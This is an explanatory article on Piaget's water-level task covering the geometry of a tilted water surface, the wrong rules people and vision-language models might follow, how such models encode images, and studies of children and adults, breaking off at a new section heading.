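# Piaget's water-level task as a test of spatial understanding in vision-language models

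## The tilted-bottle question and the rules that can answer it

The water-level task is a test of spatial understanding from developmental psychology. A person sees a tilted, empty container and shows where the surface of the water would be if the container were partly full. The correct line is always horizontal, because the surface of still water stays level however the container is tilted. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder described the task in *The Child's Conception of Space* (1948, English translation 1956). They thought that children grasp this principle at about nine, but later researchers found that many adults draw the line wrongly. More recently, researchers have given the task to vision-language models, which are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text.

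The task is hard to interpret because several rules give the right answer on the usual drawings, and one of them has nothing to do with water. Before drawing strong conclusions from a child's or a model's score, one needs to know which line each rule gives on each item.

### The question as people meet it

In the original task, Piaget and Inhelder showed children and adolescents a series of empty vessels at various angles, told them to imagine each one half full, and had them draw where they expected the water's surface to be (Dejardin, 2026, *Sex differences in Piaget's Water Level Tasks*, master's thesis, University of Vienna). Later researchers kept the question but varied the number of items, the vessels and the way people answer. The journal version of *Sex Differences in Piaget's Water Level Tasks* (Dejardin, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2026) covers studies with anywhere from one item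 to more than 200, and vessels that range from plain rectangles to round-bottomed flasks. In some studies people draw the line, and in others they choose among ready-made pictures or adjust a model of the water line with a ruler or a thread.

The tilted-bottle question has exactly one answer only if the experimenter specifies several details. In *The Price of Expertise*, Hecht and Proffitt (1995) gave adults a drawing of a beaker above a table, tilted 50 degrees clockwise. They told people to imagine an invisible hand holding the glass perfectly still, so that the water in it was at rest. They explained that the drawing was a side view, so a single line would be enough to show the surface, and that the line should touch a point marked on the right side of the glass. This point fixed the water's height on one side, which left only the direction of the line to judge. Any line within 5 degrees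 of level counted as correct.

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024), the paper behind the SPACE benchmark, poses the question as multiple choice. The model receives a picture of a container with water in it, then a picture of the same container rotated and empty, then four pictures that each show a possible water level. It has to reply with a number from 1 to 4, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

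### Direction and amount

When someone tilts a bottle without spilling, the water's surface stays level with the ground, which is called horizontality, and the amount of water stays the same. Conservation is the understanding that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. Piaget also tested it with other materials, such as rows of counters and lumps of clay. A drawing of a tilted bottle can show a level surface with the wrong amount of water, or the right amount with a sloping surface. The two ideas are easy to confuse because the tilted bottle involves both.

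A container with a rectangular cross-section and inner width w is filled to height h, then tilted by an angle t. In coordinates fixed to the container, x runs across the base from −w/2 to w/2, increasing toward the side that dips, and y runs up the walls. The level surface is then a straight line at angle t to the base, with equation y = c + x tan t for some constant c.

Conservation supplies c. The solution to NRICH's *Tilted Tank*, a school mathematics puzzle, turns on the same point: the volume does not change, the tank is equally deep from front to back throughout, and so the cross-section of the water keeps its area. The area under the sloping line is w × c, because whatever the line gains on one half of the container it loses on the other. Before the tilt the area was w × h. Hence c = h, and the surface meets the walls at

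h + (w/2) tan t on the lower side, and h − (w/2) tan t on the upper side.

When a bottle 6 cm wide is filled to 6 cm and tilted by 30 degrees, the water line moves (w/2) tan t = 3 × 0.577 = 1.73 cm along each wall. The water reaches 7.73 cm along the lower wall and 4.27 cm along the upper one. The middle of the surface is still 6 cm from the base, so the line has pivoted about its midpoint.

The formula holds only while the surface meets both side walls. In this bottle, the end of the line on the upper wall reaches the corner of the base when tan t = 2h/w = 2, a tilt of about 63 degrees. If the bottle is 12 cm tall, and so half full, the water reaches the rim at the same moment. NRICH's tank, which is 100 cm long and 40 cm high, is tilted too far for the formula to work. The water runs from the top edge to the midpoint of the base, so its cross-section is a triangle of ½ × 40 × 50 = 1,000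 square centimetres, and it would stand 10 cm deep with the tank flat. With those figures, the formula puts the surface 50 cm up a 40 cm wall at one end and 30 cm below the base at the other. The surface is still level and the amount of water is unchanged, but the formula no longer gives the points where the surface meets the tank.

### The wrong rules on the same bottle

The most common error is to follow the container-parallel rule and draw the water line parallel to the container's base. On the 6 cm bottle, this puts the line at 6 cm on both walls, 30 degrees off level. Many people make a smaller error in the same direction. The typical wrong line that Hecht and Proffitt show is 13 degrees off level, on a beaker tilted by 50 degrees.

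A second mistake is to realise that the line has to turn relative to the base but turn it the wrong way. The line then meets the lower wall at 4.27 cm and the upper wall at 7.73 cm, the correct figures swapped. It is 60 degrees off level, 30 from the bottle's tilt and 30 from the mistaken turn. Measured from the base, this line and the right one are equally steep, so a person who looks only at the container can't tell them apart. Hecht and Proffitt's scoring can also hide the mistake. They sorted wrong answers by whether the line leaned with the beaker or against it, which puts a line 60 degrees off in the direction of the tilt in the same group as one 13 degrees off.

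Both wrong lines pass through the same midpoint as the correct one, and all three enclose 36 square centimetres of water. So a person can make either mistake and still draw the right amount. A person can just as easily get the direction right and the amount wrong. A level line drawn from the old 6 cm mark on the lower wall meets the upper wall at 2.54 cm and encloses 29 percent less water.

The third rule, the page-horizontal rule, is to choose the line parallel to the bottom edge of the picture. On the tilted bottle it gives the correct angle, 0 degrees off level. The rule doesn't determine the line's height, but when the item fixes the height, as Hecht and Proffitt's does with a marked point, the answer is fully correct. The rule works because illustrators nearly always draw the ground parallel to the bottom of the page. It doesn't involve liquid or gravity, so someone who had never seen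 water could follow it.

The rules differ in their frame of reference, the thing against which one judges a direction. The container-parallel rule uses the container, the page-horizontal rule uses the page, and horizontality uses the ground. McAfee and Proffitt (1991), in *Understanding the surface orientation of liquids*, argued that adults who get the task wrong are in effect answering a different question, how water should incline relative to its container. Ordinary drawings on paper almost always show the ground parallel to the page's horizontal, so they can identify people who use the container but cannot distinguish those who use the page from those who use the ground.

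### What a rule does on the next item

A spatial invariant is a spatial relation that stays true under a class of changes. A person or model that has the invariant applies it wherever it is true and not elsewhere. A surface heuristic, or shortcut, is a rule based on how a picture or question looks, and it gives the right answer only on familiar items. A single answer rarely shows which of the two a person or model has used, so the definitions have to depend on answers to new items. The table gives the angle between each rule's water line and horizontal as the bottle turns inside an upright picture.

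| Rule | Upright | 30° tilt | 45° tilt | On its side (90°) | Upside down (180°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontality | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Container-parallel | 0° | 30° | 45° | 90° | 0° |
| Line turned the wrong way | 0° | 60° | 90° | 0° | 0° |
| Page-horizontal | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

An upright bottle, or a closed bottle standing on its cap, cannot show which rule is being used, because all the rules produce the same level line. A bottle on its side exposes the container-parallel rule but not the wrong-way turn, because a quarter turn in either direction produces the same line. Oblique tilts expose both. Tilting the bottle alone never exposes the page-horizontal rule, so the examiner has to rotate the whole picture, including the ground. If the picture is rotated by 20 degrees, the page-horizontal line will be 20 degrees off the ground.

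The other half of the definition, dropping the relation where it fails, needs some physics. A liquid's surface is perpendicular to effective gravity, which Penn State's engineering notes *Fluids in Rigid Body Motion* define as ordinary gravity combined with the reverse of the container's acceleration. In a container at rest, effective gravity points straight down, so the surface is level. The surface also stays level in a lift accelerating upward, because effective gravity gets stronger but doesn't change direction. In a container accelerating sideways, the surface tilts. LibreTexts' *Fluid in a Linearly Accelerated System* derives the tangent of the tilt angle as a/g, where a is the acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. At 5 metres per second squared, the angle is about 27 degrees.

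In a University of Maryland lecture demonstration, the most common error on the water-level task, making the surface parallel to the container's base, is the correct answer. In *Question #49* (2001), someone holds a thin, transparent container of water at rest on a slope, so the water collects at the downhill end with its surface level. Students have to say what happens when the person lets go. According to the University of Maryland's *Answer #49* (2001), the water spreads evenly along the container, with its surface parallel to the slope and the container's base. The component of gravity along the slope accelerates the container and water equally, so only the component perpendicular to the slope determines the angle of the surface. Someone who has memorized "water is always level" gets this question wrong, while someone who always makes the surface parallel to the base gets it right by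 luck. Hecht and Proffitt rule out such cases by specifying that an invisible hand holds the glass perfectly still.

### How a vision-language model takes in the picture

A typical vision-language model has three parts, as *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of visual tokens, each a list of numbers. A projector converts these tokens into a form the language model can use. The language model then processes them together with the words of the question and produces the answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that many encoders first cut the image into small square patches, perhaps 16 by 16 pixels each, and then update each patch's numbers using information from the other patches.

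According to the AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026), the encoder of the recent model Qwen3.8 processes patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then merges each block of four into one token that covers 32 by 32 pixels and carries a whole-number row and column. OpenAI also uses 32-pixel patches for its recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, so a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image is divided into 1,024 patches.

A bottle drawn 320 pixels wide spans ten tokens. A line 30 degrees off level climbs about 185 pixels from wall to wall, nearly six rows of tokens, and should be hard to miss. A line 5 degrees off, the limit of what Hecht and Proffitt would accept, climbs 28 pixels and can stay inside one row. The encoder tends to blur position within a token. The AllSpark Team compared stripe patterns that differed only by a shift of half a stripe cycle. With two cycles per token, the distance between the two patterns' features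 fell from 1.42 after the first stage to 0.07 in the final tokens. The language model can also fail to use information that survives the encoder. When the team packed 12 to 20 small shapes into a strip ten tokens long, a simple classifier could read the exact count from the tokens every time, but the language model never gave the right number. A wrong answer on a tilted bottle may therefore be weak evidence of what a model has learned about water.

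The second consequence is that the rows and columns are those of the picture, and no coordinate marks which way gravity points. A level line in an upright picture runs through tokens that share a row number. The model has to infer the direction of gravity from the content, such as a table or a floor, or from the fact that most pictures are upright. A model could therefore easily adopt the page-horizontal rule, though this does not show that any model uses it.

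Tests with rotated images give the suspicion some support. *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) reports on a model that estimates which way objects face. On images rotated by 90 degrees, its error in estimating rotation about the vertical axis rose to roughly 84 degrees, which the paper attributes to a reliance on upright scenes. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) describes a test on robot scenes in which directions followed gravity and the testers turned most of the camera images upside down. The stronger models showed a marked bias toward the usual orientation. The weaker ones had done badly from the start, and their results barely changed. OpenAI's guide warns that its models may misread rotated or upside-down images.

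*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) tested models from the Qwen and InternVL families on simple photographs of objects. When a photograph was mirrored from left to right, at most 4 percent of the left-right answers stayed the same. When it was flipped from top to bottom, 28 to 50 percent of the up-down answers did. The models may have kept some of these answers because they judge up and down by gravity. The wording is an equally possible cause, since the up-down questions were about one object being on or under another. Left-right answers seem to follow positions in the image much more closely than up-down answers do.

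### Why the right picture does not reveal the rule

Suppose the four choices for the 6 cm bottle are the correct line, the container-parallel line, the line turned the wrong way, and a line 15 degrees off level. A model that reasons from gravity picks the correct line, but so does one that looks for a line along the picture's rows. If the 15-degree line is replaced with a level line that shows 29 percent of the water missing, the page-horizontal rule can only guess between two level lines, and choosing correctly depends on knowing that the amount of water is conserved. The wrong choices therefore determine what the item tests, whatever the examiner intended. They also affect the odds of guessing correctly, since a model that can rule out only the container-parallel line improves its chance from one in four to one in three.

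A model can choose the right answer while hardly using the pictures. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) defines a non-visual shortcut as any pattern that makes the image unnecessary for a task meant to measure vision. These shortcuts can come from knowledge the model learned from its training text or from regularities in the benchmark itself. For example, more than half of the counting questions in one spatial benchmark had the answer "2". *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that an option's position in the list can affect a model's choice, and cites settings in which models scored higher with no image at all. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports an average gap of around 23 percent between multiple-choice and open-ended scores on its spatial questions, with multiple-choice scores higher. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which concerns medical images, uses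 the term "reasoning inflation" for the mistake of treating multiple-choice scores as direct evidence that a model reasoned from the image.

Models can also take a shortcut on conservation questions by favoring the answer "the same amount," which is right whenever the amount is the same. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) found that this shortcut fails on matched controls, which are items that look almost the same but have a different right answer.

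The most likely knowledge shortcut in the water-level task is the sentence "water stays level", which a model may have learned from text. A model that writes this before choosing an answer has stated the correct principle, but it still has to work out what "level" means in the picture. If the picture is upright, the edge of the page and the ground give the same answer, and the written reasoning does not show which the model used.

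## Children: Piaget and Inhelder's experiment and later tests

Piaget and Inhelder used the tilted bottle to find out what children use as a reference when judging direction. The research behind *The Child's Conception of Space* began in the mid-1930s and included thousands of interviews with children, according to Centre Jean Piaget's *La représentation de l’espace chez l’enfant* (2024). According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, Euclid's geometry was by then no longer considered the only valid description of physical space, and Piaget wanted to find a new foundation for geometry in how children develop their idea of space.

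### The 1948 experiment and its stages

The experimenters showed a child real bottles, one straight-sided and one round, partly filled with coloured water. They asked the child to guess where the water would go when the bottle tilted, and to show it with a finger on an empty bottle or by drawing on an outline. They then tilted the real bottle and asked the child to draw what was there. Some of the younger children drew the water as inaccurately as before, even though they could now see it.

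Piaget and Inhelder sorted the answers into a sequence. Up to the age of four or five, children drew no surface line, only a scribble or a blob inside the outline. Slightly older children drew a line parallel to the base at every tilt, as if the water were fixed to the bottle. Children at the next stage realised that the water moves relative to the bottle but had no settled idea of where it goes, so their lines sloped in various directions. From about seven, children got some positions right, typically the bottle lying on its side, but made mistakes on oblique ones. A bottle on its side is easy because the level line runs parallel to the long walls, so a child can copy their direction. At about nine, children immediately drew a level line for any tilt.

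This sequence is part of Piaget's general theory, in which every child passes through four stages of thought in a fixed order. Dejardin and colleagues place mastery of the tilted bottle late in the "concrete operational" stage, when children can reason logically about things they can see and handle. Piaget and Inhelder divided spatial ideas into topological (inside, touching, next to), projective (how things look from a viewpoint) and Euclidean (distances, angles and fixed axes). They treated the water line as a central test of Euclidean ideas.

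Piaget and Inhelder reasoned that the base and walls of a tilted bottle are the nearest lines for a child to copy when drawing the water. The correct water line meets the walls at a different angle for each tilt. A child who draws it correctly at 30, 45 and 110 degrees therefore can't have copied its direction from the bottle and must have taken it from something that stayed still while the bottle turned. They concluded that such a child had a system of horizontal and vertical axes, fixed outside the bottle, in which any object could have a place. They also expected a child who had completed the system to apply it everywhere at once. If so, every typically developing person older than about nine should pass.

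The argument makes a convincing case that the child uses something outside the bottle, but not a whole system of axes. A child who copied the edge of the table or of the page would draw the same lines.

### The age of mastery in later samples

Akiyama (1969), in *A Developmental Study of Conception of the Horizontality of Water Surface*, tested 413 Japanese pupils from every other grade from first to ninth, when pupils are 14 or 15. Each pupil drew the water in pictures of bottles tilted in steps of 22.5 degrees from upright to upside down. One test sheet showed round bottles on a level table, another showed square bottles on the same kind of table, and the last showed square bottles on a stand that sloped by 22.5 degrees.

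Pupils got the water line level in both kinds of bottle on the level table at ages 9 to 11, which Akiyama took as agreement with Piaget. Third graders were split almost evenly among those who made the line slope in every bottle, those who made it level only in round bottles, and those who made it level in both kinds. The round bottles were easier, presumably because they have no straight walls or flat base that could lead pupils to tilt the line.

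With the sloping stand, it was not until the ninth grade that two thirds of the pupils drew level lines on all three sheets. Akiyama found that the stand's oblique line easily influenced the drawings. Many pupils who had stopped using the bottle as their frame of reference were therefore using the surface under it instead, which is outside the bottle but is not the ground. They would have passed an ordinary item, with the bottle on a level table, and Piaget and Inhelder would have concluded that they had a coordinate system. Even the pupils who passed all three sheets may have used the edge of the paper, which stayed level throughout.

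More recently, in *Uneven development of spatial cognitive subskills in primary school children*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 462 children aged 7 to 12 in two schools in Shenyang, China, using the Silver Drawing Test, a set of drawing tasks devised by the art therapist Rawley Silver. In the water task, children were given outlines of an upright bottle on a flat surface and a tilted bottle, and drew the liquid in each as if it were half full. For comparison, they drew a house on a hillside that sloped at about 60 degrees, where the house should stand upright, not square to the slope. They also drew falling liquid levels in a row of seven identical upright cups. The table gives the percentage of children whose drawings reached the top of three scoring bands.

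| Age | Children | Water line in the tilted bottle | House on the slope | Falling levels in upright cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 77 | 33.8 | 64.9 | 97.4 |
| 8 | 74 | 36.5 | 56.8 | 97.3 |
| 9 | 75 | 36.0 | 54.7 | 96.0 |
| 10 | 81 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 93.8 |
| 11 | 70 | 54.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 12 | 85 | 57.6 | 83.5 | 96.5 |

Nearly all the children could draw the liquid surface in an upright cup, which shows that they understood the instructions. With the tilted bottle, a third already succeeded at seven, two years before Piaget's age, while 36 of the 85 twelve-year-olds had still not mastered it. The largest rise came between nine and ten, but no two neighbouring age groups differed reliably, and Fu and colleagues read the trend as gradual. Each child could still have improved suddenly, because every age group consisted of different children, and the averages would rise slowly if individuals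 made the jump at different ages. The figures do contradict a universal age for the jump, since nearly all the twelve-year-olds would have succeeded if everyone had made it by nine or soon after.

If children got both the horizontal and the vertical from a single coordinate system, we would expect them to master the two at about the same age. In this sample, children did much better on the vertical, which the hill drawing tests, than on the horizontal at age seven. They did equally well on both at ten and better on the vertical again at twelve. This is only moderate evidence against a single system, because the two drawings may differ in difficulty, but it does not support one.

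### Which wrong rule children use

Merrill, Yang and colleagues (2016) gave 153 children aged 6 to 12 the water-level task as one of several spatial tests in *Sex Differences in Using Spatial and Verbal Abilities Influence Route Learning Performance*. Each child drew the water level for 12 half-full containers tilted between 25 and 45 degrees. Two raters measured how far each line was from horizontal, and the researchers averaged each child's 12 errors. Only 14 children averaged under 10 degrees, 20 averaged between 10 and 34, and the remaining 119, or 78 percent, averaged over 35. Merrill and colleagues thought this last group was using the container's bottom as its frame of reference.

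These children did much worse than those in Shenyang. Sixty-four of the 153 were between 10 and almost 13 years old. Even if all 14 accurate children were in this group, only 22 percent of the group would have been accurate, compared with more than half of the children that age in Shenyang. The scoring probably explains part of the gap, because a child had to be nearly right on all 12 containers to average under 10 degrees of error, whereas the Shenyang children drew only one tilted bottle.

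The inference about the container's base is plausible, but an average error can't establish it. If the 12 tilts ran evenly from 25 to 45 degrees, a child who always drew the line parallel to the base would average 35 degrees off, at the edge of the worst group. So either most of the containers leaned nearer to 45 degrees, or some of the 119 drew lines further off level than the base. A child who turned the line by the right amount from the base but in the wrong direction would be off by twice the tilt. A child who did that on half the drawings and drew the other half level would also average about 35 degrees, without drawing any line parallel to the base. The errors at each tilt would distinguish this child from one who always followed the base.

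Akiyama did look at the kind of line pupils drew, with a different result. Only 12 of the 413 pupils were at the stage of drawing lines parallel to the bottom of the square bottles, while 77, including most of the first graders, drew sloping lines in both round and square bottles. Akiyama's classification differs from Merrill's, and the bottles were turned as far as upside down. Still, the result suggests that fewer schoolchildren follow a pure container-parallel rule than the usual description implies, and that many know the water shifts inside the bottle but can't say where. Piaget and Inhelder included both kinds of answer in their sequence.

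Boys do somewhat better than girls at this age. Dejardin and colleagues put the average gap among children at 0.36 standard deviations, smaller than among adults. Merrill and colleagues found no reliable sex difference on the task, which is unsurprising for a gap of that size in a sample of 153.

Akiyama also tried to teach the rule. He picked 20 pupils, five from each of the four lower stages, and tried to create a conflict between what they expected and what they saw. In the basic version with real water, the pupil tilted a round bottle in steps, watched the surface and compared it with a horizontal line on a sheet of paper behind the bottle. Pupils at higher stages used a square bottle, which the most advanced placed on a sloping stand. All 20 gave more correct answers afterwards. Nine moved up one stage, six moved up two or more, and five stayed where they were. With so few pupils, this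 is modest evidence that children can learn the rule by looking closely, but it fits badly with the idea that they must first reach a general stage of thought.

### The conservation tasks

Piaget's other well-known tests, the conservation tasks, are about amounts. The child first agrees that two things are equal, then watches the experimenter change how one looks without adding or removing anything, and then says whether they are still equal. *Embodied Action Improves Cognition in Children* (Lozada and Carro, 2016) gives a full procedure for the four standard kinds.

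For liquid, two identical containers hold the same amount, and someone pours one into a narrower container. For solid quantity, two balls of plasticine start out equal, and one is made into a long roll or a flat sheet. For number, two rows of ten coins lie side by side, and one row is spread out. For length, two identical strings lie parallel, and one is moved 20 to 30 centimetres to the side or bent into a curve. The experimenter also asks whether an ant walking along each string would travel the same distance.

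The typical mistake is to take the longer or taller thing as more. Most children under about six say that the tall, thin glass holds more than the short, wide one, because they go by the height of the liquid and ignore the width. The difference in height can be large. Liquid 5 cm deep in a glass 8 cm across will be 20 cm deep in a glass 4 cm across, because halving the width cuts the area of the surface to a quarter. On the other tasks, children who make the same mistake choose the spread-out row of coins, the long roll of plasticine or the string that sticks out further.

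Children who answer conservation questions correctly can usually explain why. UEFAP's *The Concept of Number*, a teaching text on Piaget, lists the reasons they give for number: nobody added or took anything away, one could put everything back as it was, and one could count. According to Lozada and Carro, children older than seven or eight generally understand conservation of number, length, and liquid and solid quantity. Weight follows at 9 or 10, and volume at 11 or 12. Children therefore acquire conservation in steps over several years, and any comparison with the water-level task has to specify which step.

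How the experimenter runs the task also matters. Lozada and Carro gave seven conservation tasks to 105 first graders in Argentina, with an average age of six years and eight months. Of the 47 children who watched the experimenter do the pouring and moving, 25.5 percent gave the right answer on all seven tasks and 29.8 percent on none. Of the 58 who did it themselves, 43.1 percent were right on all seven and only 3.5 percent on none. Lozada and Carro conclude that acting on the material helps children understand, but acknowledge that it may also have helped them pay attention to what had changed.

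A child who always answered "the same" could also have counted as a complete conserver, because that answer was correct on all seven tasks. The experimenters asked for reasons but classified the children by their judgments alone. Correct answers also became more frequent in both groups as the session went on, which could reflect growing understanding or children settling into an answer.

### Whether the level line depends on conservation

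People often explain the tilted-bottle error by saying that children draw the water wrongly until they acquire conservation. The terminology encourages this explanation. Van Arsdel, who tested 65 children aged six and seven four times at three-month intervals, counted tasks on the horizontal and vertical as conservation tasks, along with those on length and area. These tasks do involve conservation in a loose sense, because the direction of the water's surface, though not an amount, stays the same when the bottle is tilted.

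The usual ages are strong evidence against the simple version of this account, in which conserving liquid is enough to put the water line right. Children generally conserve liquid at seven or eight, so most eight-year-olds would be expected to draw the line level, but in Shenyang only 36.5 percent did. At twelve, more than 40 percent still had not mastered it. These figures come from different children in different countries, and Lozada and Carro's results show how far the age of conservation can shift with the procedure, but it would take a very large shift to close the gap.

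The geometry of the bottle makes it doubtful that a child must understand conservation to draw a level surface. The level line and both of the common wrong lines enclose the same amount of water, so a child who is sure that no water has gone missing has no reason to prefer the level one. The water also climbs the lower wall as the bottle tilts, so a child who believes that taller means more could draw a level surface and then say that the tilted bottle has more water.

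Piaget himself hypothesized that children need conservation of distance, the understanding that two objects stay equally far apart when, for example, someone puts a screen between them, before they can have a coordinate system. The idea has some logic, because coordinates locate things by their distance from an axis, which would not work if distances changed whenever something stood in the way. Vandeventer (1968), in *Development of Distance Conservation and the Spatial Coordinate System Reconsidered*, tested the hypothesis on 20 first-grade boys, with both drawings and real objects. The data did not support the claim that conservation of distance comes first, though 20 boys are too few to show that the claim is false. The boys did better on the coordinate tasks with objects than with drawings, while the distance tasks showed no such difference, so even the order in which the two abilities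 seem to appear could depend on the materials.

In a larger comparison, *Cognitive Development in Aborigines of Central Australia*, Dasen (1970) gave the same children tests of conservation (quantity, weight, volume and length) and spatial tasks that included the water line. The participants, mostly aged 5 to 16, were 65 Aboriginal people on a remote reserve, 100 at a mission station with a long history of contact with Europeans, and 80 European children in Canberra. Dasen predicted that Aboriginal children, because of their cultural background, would develop spatial ideas more readily than ideas of number and quantity, and the results confirmed this. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that spatial ideas strictly depend on conservation. However, it does not show whether the water-line task depends on conservation, because the spatial score combined that task with others on the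 order of objects and on rotated model landscapes.

In *The cross-cultural study of cognition and cognitive development*, a later article, Dasen concludes from this and other work that children everywhere go through Piaget's substages in the same order, but that how fast they develop a particular concept differs between cultures. If speeds can vary by concept, two abilities that appear at similar ages in Geneva need not be related.

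The decisive evidence would be a count of how many children pass the liquid conservation task, the water-level task, both or neither. If drawing the water level correctly depended on conservation, almost no child would do it while still thinking that the taller glass holds more. Without such a count, the ages, the geometry and Dasen's comparison all suggest that horizontality and conservation are separate achievements that overlap in middle childhood, and that horizontality usually comes later.

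## Adults who draw the water tilted

In 1964 the psychologist Freda Rebelsky reported that many of her university students drew the water sloping in a tilted container, although Piaget had expected everyone past the age of about nine to draw it level. Her finding led many later researchers to study adults, as Abadi (2023) recounts in *Augmented Reality Water-Level Task*, a master's thesis from York University in Toronto.

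By 1991 McAfee and Proffitt estimated from numerous studies that about 40 percent of adults fail the task. The rate varies considerably with the sample. Hecht and Proffitt report that 79.4 percent of the male students and 52.6 percent of the female students in McAfee and Proffitt's work drew a line within 5 degrees of level. Robert and Tanguay (1990) tested teachers aged 40 to 72, and only 39.4 percent of the men and 31.9 percent of the women succeeded. In *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026) gave Hecht and Proffitt's beaker drawing to students in Germany, and 54 percent of the 153 in the final analysis got it right.

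Strict scoring also lowers some people's results. Abadi had 118 students draw the water in 16 pictures of tilted bottles and scored the lines at different tolerances. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, two students got all 16 right, and with 15 degrees, 18 did. The number who got none right fell only from 35 to 32. Looser scoring therefore helps people who draw a little carelessly, but more than a quarter of these students got every picture wrong even at 15 degrees. Abadi suspects that the online format raised the failure rate.

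### Two questions about one glass

McAfee and Proffitt attributed these failures to judging the water against its container, and Hecht and Proffitt explain why this leads to error. Someone who judges against the ground only has to make the water parallel to it. Someone who judges against the container knows that the surface must turn back as the container tips forward, but can't tell how far without also measuring the container's tilt against the ground. In Hecht and Proffitt's study, the typical wrong line on a beaker tilted by 50 degrees turned the surface back by only 37 degrees, leaving it 13 degrees off horizontal.

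McAfee and Proffitt tested the idea in four experiments. The first used the ordinary paper task to sort people by whether they drew the water accurately. It also showed that encouraging people to think about the water relative to the container could make most of them fail.

Abadi reports that, in a second test, McAfee and Proffitt took pictures of tilted containers against a plain background, cropped them to a circle, and asked people to turn each picture until it looked upright. People couldn't move the water relative to the glass, so they could judge only how the whole scene was oriented relative to the ground. McAfee and Proffitt report that people performed this task accurately regardless of how they had done on paper. Abadi says more cautiously that the low scorers improved significantly but still did worse than the high scorers.

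In McAfee and Proffitt's third experiment, most of the people who failed made errors in a consistent direction rather than simply being more erratic. Among low scorers, 89 percent tended to draw lines that leaned the same way as the container, compared with 8 percent of high scorers. Everyone else's lines leaned either way about equally often.

In the fourth, McAfee and Proffitt looked for a perceptual source of this lean. According to Abadi, each picture showed a container of coloured water in front of a real scene, with the water either level or 10 degrees off. The pictures were round and turned 20 degrees to one side, so only objects in the scene showed which way was level. Both groups were slowest and made the most errors when the tilted water leaned the same way as the container. The page-horizontal rule would have failed on all of these pictures because the ground in them lay 20 degrees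 off the page's horizontal, so anyone who judged them reliably must have been using the scene.

Together the experiments are strong evidence that how the problem is posed changes how the same people perform. They are weaker evidence for McAfee and Proffitt's further claim that people who fail still have the relevant knowledge, because a person can turn a photograph until it looks usual without being able to say, or even believing, that water always stays level. The perceptual bias is also too small to explain the larger errors. Earlier work cited by Abadi found that the tilt illusion, in which a tilted frame makes a slightly tilted line look level, causes an average error of at most about 10 degrees. The waitresses who failed in Hecht and Proffitt's study were off by 27 degrees on average.

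Hecht and Proffitt proposed that people learn the wrong frame by carrying full glasses, because they watch the water against the rim to avoid spilling. If so, people who carry drinks for a living should do worst, as they did in the Munich sample. Only 13 of 40 waitresses and bartenders drew the line correctly, compared with 21 of 40 housewives and bus drivers. Two years later, Vasta and colleagues reported the opposite from North America in *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*.

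With 20 people in each occupation, either result could have been due to chance. Tenney and colleagues therefore registered their plan in advance and repeated the Munich study with 407 people. After exclusions, 59 percent of the servers and bartenders were correct, against 51 percent of the students and bus drivers, and the average errors were nearly the same, at 9.2 and 9.5 degrees. They could recruit only 17 bus drivers, so the comparison is mostly with students. Still, the results give little reason to think that carrying drinks teaches people the rule or makes them worse at applying it. People may well judge the water against the glass, but it is not known why some do and others do not.

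### Whether they know the rule

A simpler explanation is that many adults do not know that still water stays level. When Hecht and Proffitt told the Munich participants the answer afterwards, bartenders and waitresses seemed the most surprised, and some believed it only after a demonstration.

The best evidence for missing knowledge comes from Howard (1978), as described by Abadi. Howard made stereoscopic films of a bottle of Coca-Cola in front of a wall with a shelf, rotating the wall and camera so that the liquid appeared to settle at a slope. People who knew the rule that liquid settles level spotted every false film. Those who did not know it accepted slopes of up to 10 degrees in the direction of the bottle's tilt and up to 20 degrees the other way. After Howard told them the rule, 8 of 12 identified the false films perfectly. One participant remembered the rule halfway through and made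 no mistakes from then on. Stating the rule should not have helped so much if the errors came only from how people framed the problem.

But being able to state the rule does not reliably go with drawing the line correctly. Myer and Hensley (1984) tested 85 university students and found that 37 percent of those who drew accurately could not state the rule, while 28 percent of those who drew badly could. Liben and Golbeck (1984) found that telling people the rule before the task improved their drawings but did not close the gap between men and women.

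Adults do not reliably learn the rule by looking, either. Thomas and colleagues (1973) tested 24 women who did not know it. In each of 24 rounds, the women adjusted a pretend water line in an empty bottle and could check it against a real half-full bottle at the same tilt. At the end, only three could set the line correctly without the real bottle. Piaget and Inhelder had seen something similar in young children.

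### Whether they can see what is level

Perhaps some adults cannot judge whether a line is level when it is inside a tilted object. They might then know that water stays level but draw it badly, or they might never have noticed that it does, because the water in a tilted glass has always looked slightly sloped to them. Sholl and Liben (1995) found that people who did badly on the drawing task were also worse at picking out level liquid edges in video clips and more susceptible to the tilt illusion.

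Howard's result counts against perception as the main cause, because people who had accepted sloping liquid could see that it sloped once they knew what to look for. The high scorers in Sholl and Liben's study may also have done better on the clips because they knew the rule rather than because they saw more accurately.

In *Haptic perception of the horizontal by blind and low-vision individuals* (2001), Heller, Brackett and colleagues tested whether blind people struggle with the rule, as they should if people learn it mainly by watching water. Participants chose from four raised-line drawings the one that showed the water correctly in a tilted jar. People with low vision had near perfect scores. People blind from birth did slightly worse than blindfolded sighted people and people who had lost their sight later, though the difference from the late-blind group was not significant. Heller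 and colleagues concluded that a person can understand the rule without ever having seen water.

Papadopoulos (2011), in *Piaget's water-level task*, compared four groups of 14 children and adolescents: blind, low vision, sighted but blindfolded, and sighted and able to look. Being able to see affected performance, but the blind participants seemed to do better than the blindfolded ones. The two studies disagree about which of these two groups does better, which is unsurprising with 14 people in a group. Neither result fits the idea that an accurate answer depends on years of looking at level water. The blindfolded participants may have had difficulty because they had to work by touch, which the blind participants do every day.

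### Effort and misreading

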